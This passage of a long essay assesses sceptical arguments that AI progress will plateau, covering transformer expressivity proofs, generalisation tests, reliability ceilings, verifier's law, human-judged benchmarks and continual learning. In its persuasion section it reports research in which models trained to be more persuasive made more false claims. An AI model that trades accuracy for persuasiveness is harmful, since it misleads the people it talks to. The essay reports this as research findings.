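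| Cause | Proposed, with little direct evidence | Insight may be needed to automate insight, but nobody has tested this |
| Flat progress | Fails on open mathematics problems | Nobody has measured it |
| Rival explanations | Simple blunders could explain the board games | Poor judgement of evidence could explain the rejected projects |
| Dated prediction | Yes, for the end of 2027 | None in the discussion |

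Lunt's proposed causes are mainly the network's shape and fixed weights, which need separate treatment. He does better than most sceptics on the last criterion, because he predicted that AI would make no important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027 "except by accident". If the unit distance result counts as such a breakthrough, his prediction failed within a year. Bloom calls that result and two other solutions a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research.

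Repeating an attempt is one way to check whether a success was an accident. Astra resolved one of the Erdős conjectures in all six attempts and another in all four, which is hard to attribute to luck. Lunt also said he would credit AI only for what it did by itself, and the Erdős attempts had no human guidance. He could reply that mathematics isn't science, or that these results aren't important enough, but that would be ad hoc unless he also named a result that would count.

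Lunt also predicted that by that date AI won't have fully automated AI research and won't outperform most AI researchers or coders. These predictions could still come true, but that would do little to support his view, because some of his opponents expect the same. Someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* replied that he agreed with most of Lunt's list as a median expectation, though he thought models might already be telling new and funny jokes. The prediction about breakthroughs better distinguishes Lunt's view from that of people who expect steady progress, and so far it is doing badly.

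## Limits that follow from the architecture

Lunt blamed the models' lack of insight partly on their architecture. He argued that because GPT-3 has 96 layers, it can't solve a problem that takes more than 96 steps while producing a single token. A claim like this is promising for a sceptic because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what models get wrong and, if true, should be provable.

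Lunt's example was the Collatz process, which starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the process goes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is eight steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Lunt expected a model to fail if it had to give the step count for 27 in its next token, unless it had memorised the answer.

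### How much a transformer can do in one run

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network whose layers each have two parts. The first part, attention, gives each token's position a weighted average of information from the positions before it, with more weight on information that seems relevant. The second part is a small network that processes the result at each position separately. Each layer processes all positions at the same time and passes its results to the next layer. A longer prompt adds positions but not layers, so the longest chain of operations that each depend on the previous result is about as long for a prompt of ten words as for one of 10,000.

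Even so, the fact that 111 is more than 96 proves nothing by itself, because many calculations have shortcuts. Adding 128 numbers in sequence takes 127 additions, but adding them in pairs, with all the pairs at once, takes only seven rounds. The Collatz process also has a shortcut, because the last eight binary digits of a number determine its next eight halvings and any triplings between them. A program with a table of 256 rows could jump over eight halvings with one multiplication and one addition, so the path from 27, which contains 70 halvings, would take nine jumps. Nothing suggests that GPT-3 learned this shortcut, but a proof would have to rule out all possible shortcuts, including this one.

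### What Merrill and Sabharwal proved

Computer scientists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n. TC⁰ includes nontrivial problems, such as multiplying or sorting long lists of numbers.

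Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain the basic argument in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. One builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins the circuits together. The circuits need majority gates because attention takes averages. Each layer adds a fixed amount of depth and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth.

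Keeping track of five cups probably lies outside TC⁰. Each cup has a different coin under it, someone swaps two cups at a time, n times in all, and the task is to say where every coin has ended up. With four cups, a circuit of fixed depth can do this for any number of swaps. With five, most specialists believe no such circuit of reasonable size exists. If they are right, no transformer can always give the answer immediately, no matter how many parameters it has or how much data it trained on.

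The theorem has conditions, most of which Merrill and Sabharwal state themselves:

- The numbers inside the network may have more digits for longer inputs, but only in proportion to the logarithm of n. This is generous to the transformer, since real ones use a fixed number of digits.
- It applies only to large enough inputs and exact answers. A model could solve every case up to some length, or most cases at any length.
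- The list of excluded tasks depends on conjectures. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows like some power of n.
- The model may not read its own output and continue from there.

Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that the limit comes from parallelism, which developers can't easily give up. Transformers are practical to train at a huge scale because they process all positions in parallel, and any equally parallel design will probably have a similar limit. If so, a sceptic could argue that scaling itself keeps models shallow.

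### What changes when the model writes out its working

The last condition excludes chain of thought, which nearly every leading model now uses. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal removed it and asked how much a transformer can compute if it may write a certain number of tokens before it answers:

| Written steps allowed | With an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can compute |
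|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Little more, if anything |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | A million for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof for the last two rows shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look back to the last time the machine was there.

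This proof assumes an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design, although Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the written working. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

The threat to Lunt's example disappears once the model can write out its steps. Each of the 111 steps only requires halving a number or tripling it and adding one, and the model has all 96 layers available for each step. The numbers never exceed four digits, so the working takes a few hundred tokens. Errors could still accumulate, as in the 100-step proofs, but a model that can run code avoids that risk with a few lines.

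A proof that a system can't do a task one way leaves open whether it can do the task another way. The simplest neural networks of the 1960s, which had a single layer of adjustable weights, can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof of this limit still holds, but adding a second layer solves the problem.

### Do written steps lose too much?

Lunt knew that models can write out their working, but he called chain of thought a hack. He asked readers to imagine solving a hard problem while someone wiped their memory every ten seconds, leaving them only the one word they had written down each time. They would lose their hunches about which approaches looked promising and any half-formed abstractions.

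The comparison exaggerates, because the memory isn't wiped. As Merrill and Sabharwal define a transformer, each new token can draw on all the earlier internal states, not just on the earlier words. But those states pass only from lower layers to higher ones. If GPT-3 works something out in layer 90, layers 91 to 96 can use it at later tokens, but the first 90 layers can use it only if the model writes it down. This is a real bottleneck, because a token from GPT-3's vocabulary carries less than 16 bits, whereas each layer passes on 12,288 numbers per token, or nearly 200,000 bits if each number takes 16.

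Solving a problem may also take too many written steps to be practical. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets is probably outside TC⁰, and the method in the 2023 proof takes about n² written steps for an input of n tokens. For 10,000 tokens, that is 100 million steps, or nearly 12 days at 100 tokens a second. Better methods may need fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps will often be impractical.

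An experiment could separate the two problems. Researchers would train two models on the same data with the same computing power. One would pass only its written tokens and the usual attention states from one run to the next, while the other would also feed its final internal state back into the first layer. Both would then attempt problems with a known minimum number of sequential steps, with increasing room for working. If the first model caught up as it got more room, the bottleneck would only add a cost, which researchers could compare with the price of human work. If it levelled off while the second kept improving, Lunt's objection would be much stronger.

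*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to such a test. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model reads a long series of operations on variables and must give their final values. At the easiest level, variables never change after their first assignment. At the second level, new values overwrite old ones. At the third, a variable's new value depends on its old one, as in "add 5 to x". At the hardest level, variables swap values, as the cups do.

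Small transformers trained directly on these problems didn't fully master the swaps, even in sequences no longer than those they were trained on. Small recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one token to the next, mastered them, and the better of two versions also handled sequences about ten times as long. This supports Lunt's view that recurrence helps. But a seven-billion-parameter model that combined attention with recurrence and was trained on ordinary text did no better than chance on the swaps at any length. Evidently, a suitable architecture isn't enough if training doesn't teach the model to use it.

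Four leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. In theory, a transformer that writes down the result of every change can solve all four levels, so the failures don't show that the architecture makes the problems impossible. The models may have written too little or made too many mistakes. With 5,000 changes, a model that handles each one correctly 99.9% of the time gets the final answer right less than 1% of the time, while one at 99.99% succeeds about 61% of the time. Varying how much the models can write and counting their errors per change would show which explanation is right.

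### Can networks only interpolate?

Another claim about architecture is that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they answer new questions based on how similar those questions are to training examples. If that were true, models could never learn a rule that their training data didn't display. Such claims are hard to test on a large model, because nobody can be sure what its training data contained.

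In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested a small transformer on a task where interpolation must fail. The model is given a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, and predicts how the row will change. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can have eight patterns, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid one entry by not scoring the model's predictions where that pattern occurred.

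Suppose the hidden pattern is 101. It contains two 1s, so the right answer is 0. The three most similar patterns, 001, 111 and 100, all have the answer 1, because changing any single cell turns an even count into an odd one. A method that copies the nearest examples therefore gets the hidden pattern wrong. Gray proved the same for several more sophisticated methods based on similarity.

The transformer could still find the answer because it predicted four moments in succession, using each prediction as input for the next. A wrong value at a hidden position led to wrong predictions nearby at later moments, and those did count against it. The model recovered the hidden entry in 8 of 80 short training runs, which covered all eight choices of entry. With longer training on the entries it had mostly failed to recover, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs, and the best models got every case right. On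 a related rule with a wider neighbourhood and eight hidden entries, models that predicted only one moment ahead did no better than always giving the most common hidden answer.

In a second experiment, a model learned to work out which two operations connected some numbers and then apply them to another number. Training covered 48 of the 49 possible pairs, so the model had seen the individual operations in the missing pair but not that combination. On the missing pair, accuracy ranged from 28% to 73% in the four cases Gray examined most closely, while the best similarity-based method never exceeded about 18%.

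A transformer can learn a rule entry it was never shown directly, which refutes the claim that the architecture makes this impossible. The data did determine the answer, though, and Gray confirmed that two successive moments were enough to work out the hidden values by algebra, while one was not. The model inferred a missing piece of a rule from its consequences, which is impressive but much less than inventing a theory. The networks had only two layers and the tasks were artificial, and Gray warns that the result doesn't show that large language models do this, that ordinary text gives them enough indirect evidence, or that scaling will continue to work.

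A defender of the interpolation claim could reply that the network does interpolate, but in an internal representation it learned. The defender could point out that simple methods were able to read the hidden answer from the transformer's internal states after it had processed the patterns. But building a representation in which the right answer is nearby already involves most of the steps in finding the rule. If "interpolation" includes building that representation, the claim no longer implies that models can't learn new rules, so it gives no reason to expect a plateau.

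### Ceilings from missing information

Some theoretical limits published in 2026 apply to any architecture, because they concern what the model knows about the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each task:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book "the usual restaurant", and eight restaurants are equally likely, which is three bits of uncertainty. Other details in the request narrow them down to two, so the prompt supplies two of the three bits and the ceiling, I(X;Y)/H(Y), is 2/3. This ceiling is not a success rate, since a guess between the two restaurants is right half the time. No amount of training or reasoning would let the model determine which of the two the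 person meant.

The calculation assumes that the model sees only the prompt. If it can check a calendar or ask, the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar calls this part of the gap resolvable and distinguishes it from a subjective part, which exists when no fact determines the right output, as with the best ending for a story. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have no gap. As evidence, Majumdar points out that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near it. But that comparison relies on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, which can't distinguish a permanent ceiling from a temporary one.

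*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats language as a channel of limited capacity. If people might have more tasks in mind than their prompts can distinguish, some tasks will produce the same prompt, and the model must sometimes do the wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. True severities of 0.71 and 0.79 both become an 8, so even a perfect model can't tell them apart from the number, although they may call for different treatment.

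This assumes a fixed limit on how much the model learns about the task. An answer on a ten-point scale carries little more than three bits, but a second answer that divides each point into ten would cut the typical error to a tenth. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory may also help, though they note that a model has to compress whatever it receives into an internal state of limited size. They also describe a second limit, which arises when safety rules forbid the answer the user needs. Changing the rules would remove this limit, but a more capable model would still face it.

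Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, considers two equally common situations that look identical to a system but require opposite answers. The system's average accuracy on the pair can't exceed 50%, however long it reasons, but one bit of information that tells the situations apart removes this limit. Liu therefore distinguishes reasoning, which makes better use of the distinctions a system already has, from new observations, tools and memory, which can add distinctions or actions. A tool that only rearranges information the system already had doesn't add any distinctions.

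So better access to information removes most of these limits. The rest come from facts that nobody can obtain and from matters of taste, and people face them too. A human assistant who got the same message about the restaurant would also have to guess. These results may explain why a chatbot with a short prompt disappoints its users, but they don't identify any task that a person can do and a model with the same information can't.

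### How far a proof can support a forecast

Of the criteria for a principled difference, proofs best satisfy blind definition, because whether a problem is in TC⁰ does not depend on how any model scores on it. Specialists may be unable to determine whether a particular problem belongs to the class, but they cannot redefine the class after seeing the results. Unlike most sceptics' arguments, the theorem also identifies a cause, the fixed number of layers.

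Merrill and Sabharwal list planning in general among the problems that a transformer can't solve perfectly in one run. Whether this limit predicts failure depends on the system being tested. o1-preview solved more Blocksworld planning problems than a sceptic would have expected from applying the limit to all language models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the problems were small and the model wrote out its reasoning.

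Seemingly minor assumptions in a proof can matter too. A 2025 theorem states that a certain type of recurrent network can't determine whether a string's length is even or odd. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a network of this type that uses the rounding to get the answer. In the paper's experiments, small networks of this type also handled the "add 5 to x" problems, which earlier theory had seemed to show they couldn't solve.

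A theorem of this kind is unlikely to show that a system that can write out its working and run programs can't do AI research or learn a job. Given enough steps, such a system can compute whatever an ordinary computer can, so an impossibility proof would have to apply to computers in general. Progress could plausibly still plateau because the necessary working costs too much or because training doesn't find weights that make good use of it, but these obstacles depend on prices and training methods, which change from year to year.

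## Unfamiliar tasks and tasks that are hard to check

A network's design may allow it to do a task that its training never teaches it. Two proposed differences between the tasks models fail at and the tasks they master concern what training fails to teach. The first is that models fail at tasks too unlike their training data, and the second is that they improve slowly at tasks whose results are hard to score. Each has a plausible cause, but each is easy to state in a way that no result could refute.

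### Marcus and the even numbers

Gary Marcus has argued since a 1998 paper that neural networks generalise within the range of data they were trained on and tend to fail outside it. In Communications of the ACM, he traces this argument from that paper to the reasoning models of 2025.

In one of his early experiments, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers. The training examples were all even numbers, so the last digit was always 0 in binary. When he gave the network an odd number, it copied the other digits correctly but ended with 0. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies could do better on a comparable problem. After listening to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", the babies could tell that pattern from another one even when all the syllables were new.

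The network's rule fitted its examples perfectly. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" give the same answer for every even binary number, just as "green" and "grue" both describe every emerald examined so far. People find the first rule far more natural, but the network didn't prefer it. So a network can pick the wrong rule when two rules fit its data, but we can't infer from this how often that happens to a model trained on trillions of varied tokens. Gray's small transformer sometimes found the right rule where copying similar examples would have failed.

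In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as harmless or malignant very accurately. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions. Even before testing such a network at a clinic where nobody uses a ruler, we would expect it to do worse there.

Marcus's main example from 2025 is less clear. He cites the Tower of Hanoi as a problem on which reasoning models fail beyond their training distribution, but he also complains that code for solving it is freely available on the web, which would make it one of the most familiar puzzles. He could reply that programs for the puzzle are common but full lists of moves for eight disks are rare. That distinction would be reasonable if he had drawn it before seeing the results.

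Two readers commented that models had solved the puzzle for them with eight or nine disks, and one wondered whether OpenAI had adjusted its model to make that work. Marcus could say that the puzzle was now inside the distribution if OpenAI had done so, or that it must have been inside already if it hadn't. Neither answer would count against him unless he specifies the distribution's boundary some other way.

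### Ruthenis's islands of competence

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis made the broader claim that models are competent only at problems whose solutions appear in the training data and at problems very similar to those. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at a closely related one, even though any person who could do the first could do the second. He thought people overestimate how far models generalise because they have a poor idea of what the training data contain.

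He may be right about that, but it makes his claim hard to test. Someone who can't inspect the training data can explain any success by assuming that the data contained a similar solution, and any failure by assuming that it didn't. The claim that models fail at tasks outside their distribution would then be circular and wouldn't help predict the next result.

There are ways out of the circle. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish the full training data of their models, so researchers can search for similar problems before running a test. Unsolved problems are useful too, because their solutions can't be in the data. (Somebody first has to check that they really are unsolved, which GPT-5's ten Erdős problems weren't.)

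GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open conjectures count against Ruthenis's claim if "immediate neighbourhood" means minor variations on a known solution. If the phrase covers any rearrangement of known techniques, the solutions may be compatible with the claim. But the phrase would then also cover a great deal of human research, and the claim would no longer imply that such research is beyond models.

Ruthenis expected language models to be useful tools in the 2030s but not AGI. He mostly expected them to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and they saturated its hardest tier in September 2026. He also wrote that if mathematics were "solved", this might invalidate the rest of his predictions. He didn't say what would count as solving it, so it is unclear how much the 2026 results count against his other predictions.

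### Measuring familiarity before the test

In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues avoided the circularity by estimating how often tasks and answers appear in ordinary text, independently of how well models did on them. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

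One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the message was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, even though decoding takes the same steps in both cases. GPT-4 was also much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often on the web.

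McCoy and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 with o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, a slightly wider gap in percentage points than before. But o1-preview did nearly as well on improbable messages as GPT-4 had done on probable ones. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, except on some harder versions.

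Researchers can also alter a test item without changing its logic. In the Apple study with the kiwi problem, adding irrelevant remarks lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, but o1-preview's by only about 17. Later models also did better on disguised planning problems, though the disguise still lowered every model's accuracy.

A more recent test, *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) by Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra, sets problems in programming languages that almost nobody uses. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands and was invented mainly as a joke. Model developers have little reason to collect training data for such languages. Leading models that scored 85% to 95% on standard programming tests scored at most 11% on comparable problems in these languages.

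Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this large drop. A good Python programmer would also struggle with Brainfuck, since even adding two numbers takes a loop. A more informative test would give models and programmers the same manual for an invented language that is as convenient as Python but has new words and grammar. If the programmers were soon writing working code and the models weren't, unfamiliarity would be much harder to dismiss as the cause.

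On the evidence so far, models are more likely to succeed at familiar tasks, by an amount that varies between models. Ilya Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That could remain true for years without making any particular task impossible for them, because worse generalisation can mean needing more examples, which developers can often supply.

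### Why training favours what a program can score

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a different weakness. If nobody can score a model's attempts, there is nothing to reinforce.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, turned this into a rule in July 2025, which he called verifier's law. It states that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei listed five properties that make a task verifiable:

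- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The score distinguishes better solutions from worse ones, instead of only right from wrong.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it more simply that November, writing that traditional software automates whatever people can specify, while the new kind automates whatever they can verify. He added that a model must be able to restart the task and attempt it many times. He thought this explained why models were advancing faster in mathematics and code than in creative and strategic work.

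The fourth of Wei's properties matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a grader scores each answer as good or bad and is right 95% of the time. Good answers then get a good score 95% of the time and bad answers 5% of the time, a difference of 90 percentage points. If the grader is right only 60% of the time, the difference is 20 points. Telling a good method from a bad one with the same confidence takes a number of scores proportional to

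a(1 − a) / (2a − 1)²

where a is the grader's accuracy. This is 0.059 for the better grader and 6 for the worse one, so the worse one has to score about 100 times as many attempts. If an expert charges $50 for each judgement, a million judgements cost $50 million, while a program might run a million tests for a few hundred dollars.

More scores help only if the grader's errors are random. If a grader consistently prefers long and confident answers, a developer who collects more of its scores will get a model that writes longer and more confident answers.

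In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond fields where results are easy to verify. He allowed that using one model to judge another might help, but expected a one-off improvement. He also argued that finding new paradigms in mathematics isn't easy to verify, even though proofs are.

Someone can accept most of this and still expect AGI soon. One respondent to *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?* agreed that reinforcement learning works directly only on problems with verifiable solutions. The respondent said it was unclear how far the resulting abilities would carry over to other tasks, and that they might carry over further in larger models. The respondent thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2029, with a lower chance per year after that.

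### What the benchmark trend leaves out

These points matter for Eli Lifland's forecasting method, which starts from a benchmark and adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and the real job. According to titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, this "benchmarks and gaps" method was one of two behind the timelines in *AI 2027*. Lifland began with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments. He gave about a 50% chance that models would saturate it by the end of 2025, and thought it plausible that AI would speed up algorithmic progress fivefold by the end of 2028.

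The research tasks in RE-Bench are as easy to check as research gets. People and models can submit preliminary solutions, see their scores, and try again, so a model can make many small variations and keep whichever scores best. Someone deciding what to study next year has no such score for comparing the options.

In the most thorough reply to Lifland, a commenter argued that progress is probably slower on whatever developers can't measure, because working towards a benchmark raises scores on it more than the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists see the same effect in people. Coaching someone on an intelligence test raises their score but makes it a worse guide to how they will do at other things. Working towards many benchmarks may produce a model that is good at anything resembling a benchmark, including benchmarks it has never seen.

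If so, using the speed of benchmark progress to estimate how fast Lifland's gaps will close makes the timelines too short.

The commenter's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have beaten them in a programming contest but couldn't do their job for even an hour without help. They couldn't say exactly what it lacked, but their suggestions included taste, seeing what matters in a messy situation, and asking a question when a request is unclear.

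This is a good criticism of the forecasting method, but the claim that the missing abilities were "not improving much" is weaker, because the commenter had only personal experience to go on. If an ability stops being a gap as soon as somebody measures it, nobody can show that a gap has closed quickly. *Comments on AI 2027* contains a related objection, that people discover new gaps once models have crossed the ones they listed. The respondent argued that earlier benchmarks had more obviously been far from the real goal, but accepted that chess was a warning, since people once thought it would require general intelligence.

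Developers could also start measuring more tasks. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* points out that anything a program can grade can become an environment for reinforcement learning. This supports the commenter's case, since benchmark scores would then improve faster than performance on other tasks. But it also makes a gap easier to close once somebody has worked out how to grade the task.

### When people judge the work

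Researchers can test whether unmeasured abilities lag behind measured ones by having people judge work that models have already produced. Developers can't have trained those models towards judgements that didn't exist yet.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed a sample of the solutions, including ones that had passed, and found none ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code.

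In the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed solutions by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human solutions that the projects had accepted. Overall, models scored about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests.

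Scores based on the maintainers' judgement were rising, but by roughly ten percentage points a year less than the test scores. METR was less certain of this difference in speed than of the gap between the scores themselves. It also noted that the models could not revise their work after a review, which human contributors normally can do. The results suggest that the maintainer-based scores are improving but lag behind the test scores, perhaps by a growing margin.

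The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, is a much harder test. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product videos, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. The average project took about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

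The best system at first, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 later succeeded on nine (3.75%), but with numbers this small, the rise could be chance. These scores come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra or its rivals could do now. Even in the original study, newer systems generally did better when evaluators compared AI systems' work with one another's, though all of them were far below the freelancers.

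The low scores support the argument about checkability less strongly than they seem to, because some of the failures were easy to check. Some systems delivered corrupt or empty files, and many left out parts of the project. A program can easily detect that a file won't open or that a video lasts eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes. Other failures were matters of quality that only a person could judge. The projects were also long and often required working with video, sound or three-dimensional models, so the low scores have several possible causes.

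OpenAI's GDPval helps separate some of these causes, because people also judge the work but the tasks are shorter and more self-contained. Professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's report, spreadsheet or presentation with one by an experienced person, without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-4o's work as good or better about 12% of the time, and GPT-5's about 39%. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

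So models can improve very quickly even at tasks that depend on human judgement. Those who think progress depends on checkability could reply that GDPval is itself a benchmark, and developers have worked towards it since OpenAI published it in September 2025. That probably explains part of the improvement. If so, paying professionals to compare documents was enough to let developers narrow the gap.

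The rejected research projects in the test by Kirgis and colleagues fit the commenter's argument better, but a shortage of good ideas would explain the rejections just as well.

### Persuasion and the price of a grader

Language models can excel at tasks that a program can't score. Persuasion is one such task, because no program can reliably tell from a conversation whether it changed someone's mind. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

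This doesn't refute Wei's rule, because persuasion is measurable in principle. Researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation, or count the money they give, though this is slower and more expensive than running a program. Models also start with an advantage, because their pretraining data contain many arguments, and training on people's preferences between answers may reward some of the qualities that make an argument persuasive.

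Developers can use such measurements to make models more persuasive, as Hackenburg and others showed in an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025. They tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Using data on which conversations had changed people's minds, they trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The model holding the conversation then used those predictions to choose its replies. Training aimed at persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but the more persuasive systems tended to make more false claims.

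Both results matter for tasks that are hard to check. With enough human judgements, a developer can build an automatic grader for a task that had none. The model will then improve at whatever the grader rewards, which may not be everything the developer wanted. Measuring only how many minds had changed would have shown clear progress and missed the decline in accuracy.

### Applying the criteria

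Both proposals have a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, models can't do tasks that are unfamiliar or hard to check. In the weak version, models are less reliable at such tasks and need longer to master them.

| Criterion | Familiarity | Checkability |
|---|---|---|
| Blind definition | Passes if researchers measure it from text; fails if they infer it from failure | Mostly passes, since people can rate tasks on Wei's five properties in advance |
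| Backtest | Strong version fails on disguised planning and open conjectures; weak version passes | Strong version fails on essays and conversation; weak version passes for gains from reinforcement learning |
| Cause | Well supported: prediction rewards what is common in text | Well supported: without a score there is nothing to reinforce |
| Flat progress | No: models have improved on rare and reworded items | No: work that people judge has improved, though more slowly in METR's comparison |
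| Rival explanations | Partly excluded by McCoy and colleagues' matched tasks; not by rare programming languages | Not excluded, since hard-to-check projects are often long and varied too |
| Dated prediction | None from Marcus; loose ones from Ruthenis | The commenter expected the failure to be clear by about 2027 or 2028 |

Language models became good at writing letters and summarising novels largely through pretraining and training on people's preferences, without any program that could distinguish a good letter from a bad one. A sceptic in 2020 who thought progress depended on automatic scoring would have wrongly expected them to stay poor at both. The argument about checkability therefore applies only to the stage of training that uses automatic scoring, though that stage has produced much of the recent progress.

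### A plateau, a lag or a moving boundary

The weak version of the familiarity explanation predicts that the boundary between the tasks models fail at and those they master will move as developers add data. Collecting examples of a neglected type of task makes it familiar, and models improve at it and at similar tasks. Progress would plateau only if the tasks that matter were so varied, or so new each time, that no amount of data could prepare a model for them. Marcus and Ruthenis believe something like this, but the results on altered and rare items show that models are getting better at handling unfamiliar items.

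Models' abilities on hard-to-check tasks should lag behind their abilities on checkable ones. The lag is more serious if those abilities also improve more slowly. Suppose the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months for checkable work and every year for the rest. After two years, checkable tasks will be 64 times as long and the others only four times as long, and the others will need four more years to reach 64 times. A forecast that applied the faster trend to all work would be badly wrong, even though models were still improving at both kinds.

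Developers can shorten the lag by paying for graders, as the persuasion research and GDPval suggest. How well this works depends on how much each judgement costs and how soon someone can make it. A company can pay accountants to compare thousands of spreadsheets in a month, but it may take five years to find out whether a line of research was a good choice, and the outcome will still depend partly on luck.

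For those decisions, developers could instead train a model only on text from before 2015, for example, have it choose between research directions that were open then, and score its choices by what happened later. But there are far fewer such decisions than mathematics problems, and nobody knows what would have come of the directions that researchers didn't pursue. If models learn good judgement only from this kind of feedback, progress on research could slow sharply, though it needn't if enough of that judgement carries over from tasks with quick feedback.

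## Tasks that require learning while doing them

People usually acquire that sort of judgement on the job. A new employee makes mistakes, learns what the boss wants, and is far more useful after six months than in the first week. A language model that starts a job in January still has the same weights in June. If the job requires skill that only months of practice can build, models might always do it like beginners, even if each new version starts out better than the last.

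Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for its importance in an essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He was most bothered that the models didn't get better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but he could teach a model only by rewriting its instructions.

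He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next student, who then has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student would learn that way, however good the notes became. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

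### Context, notes and weights

A model can learn from the text in its context. When Patel rejected a paragraph and showed the model his own version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. The improvement disappeared when the session ended, because it depended on text that the next session didn't contain.

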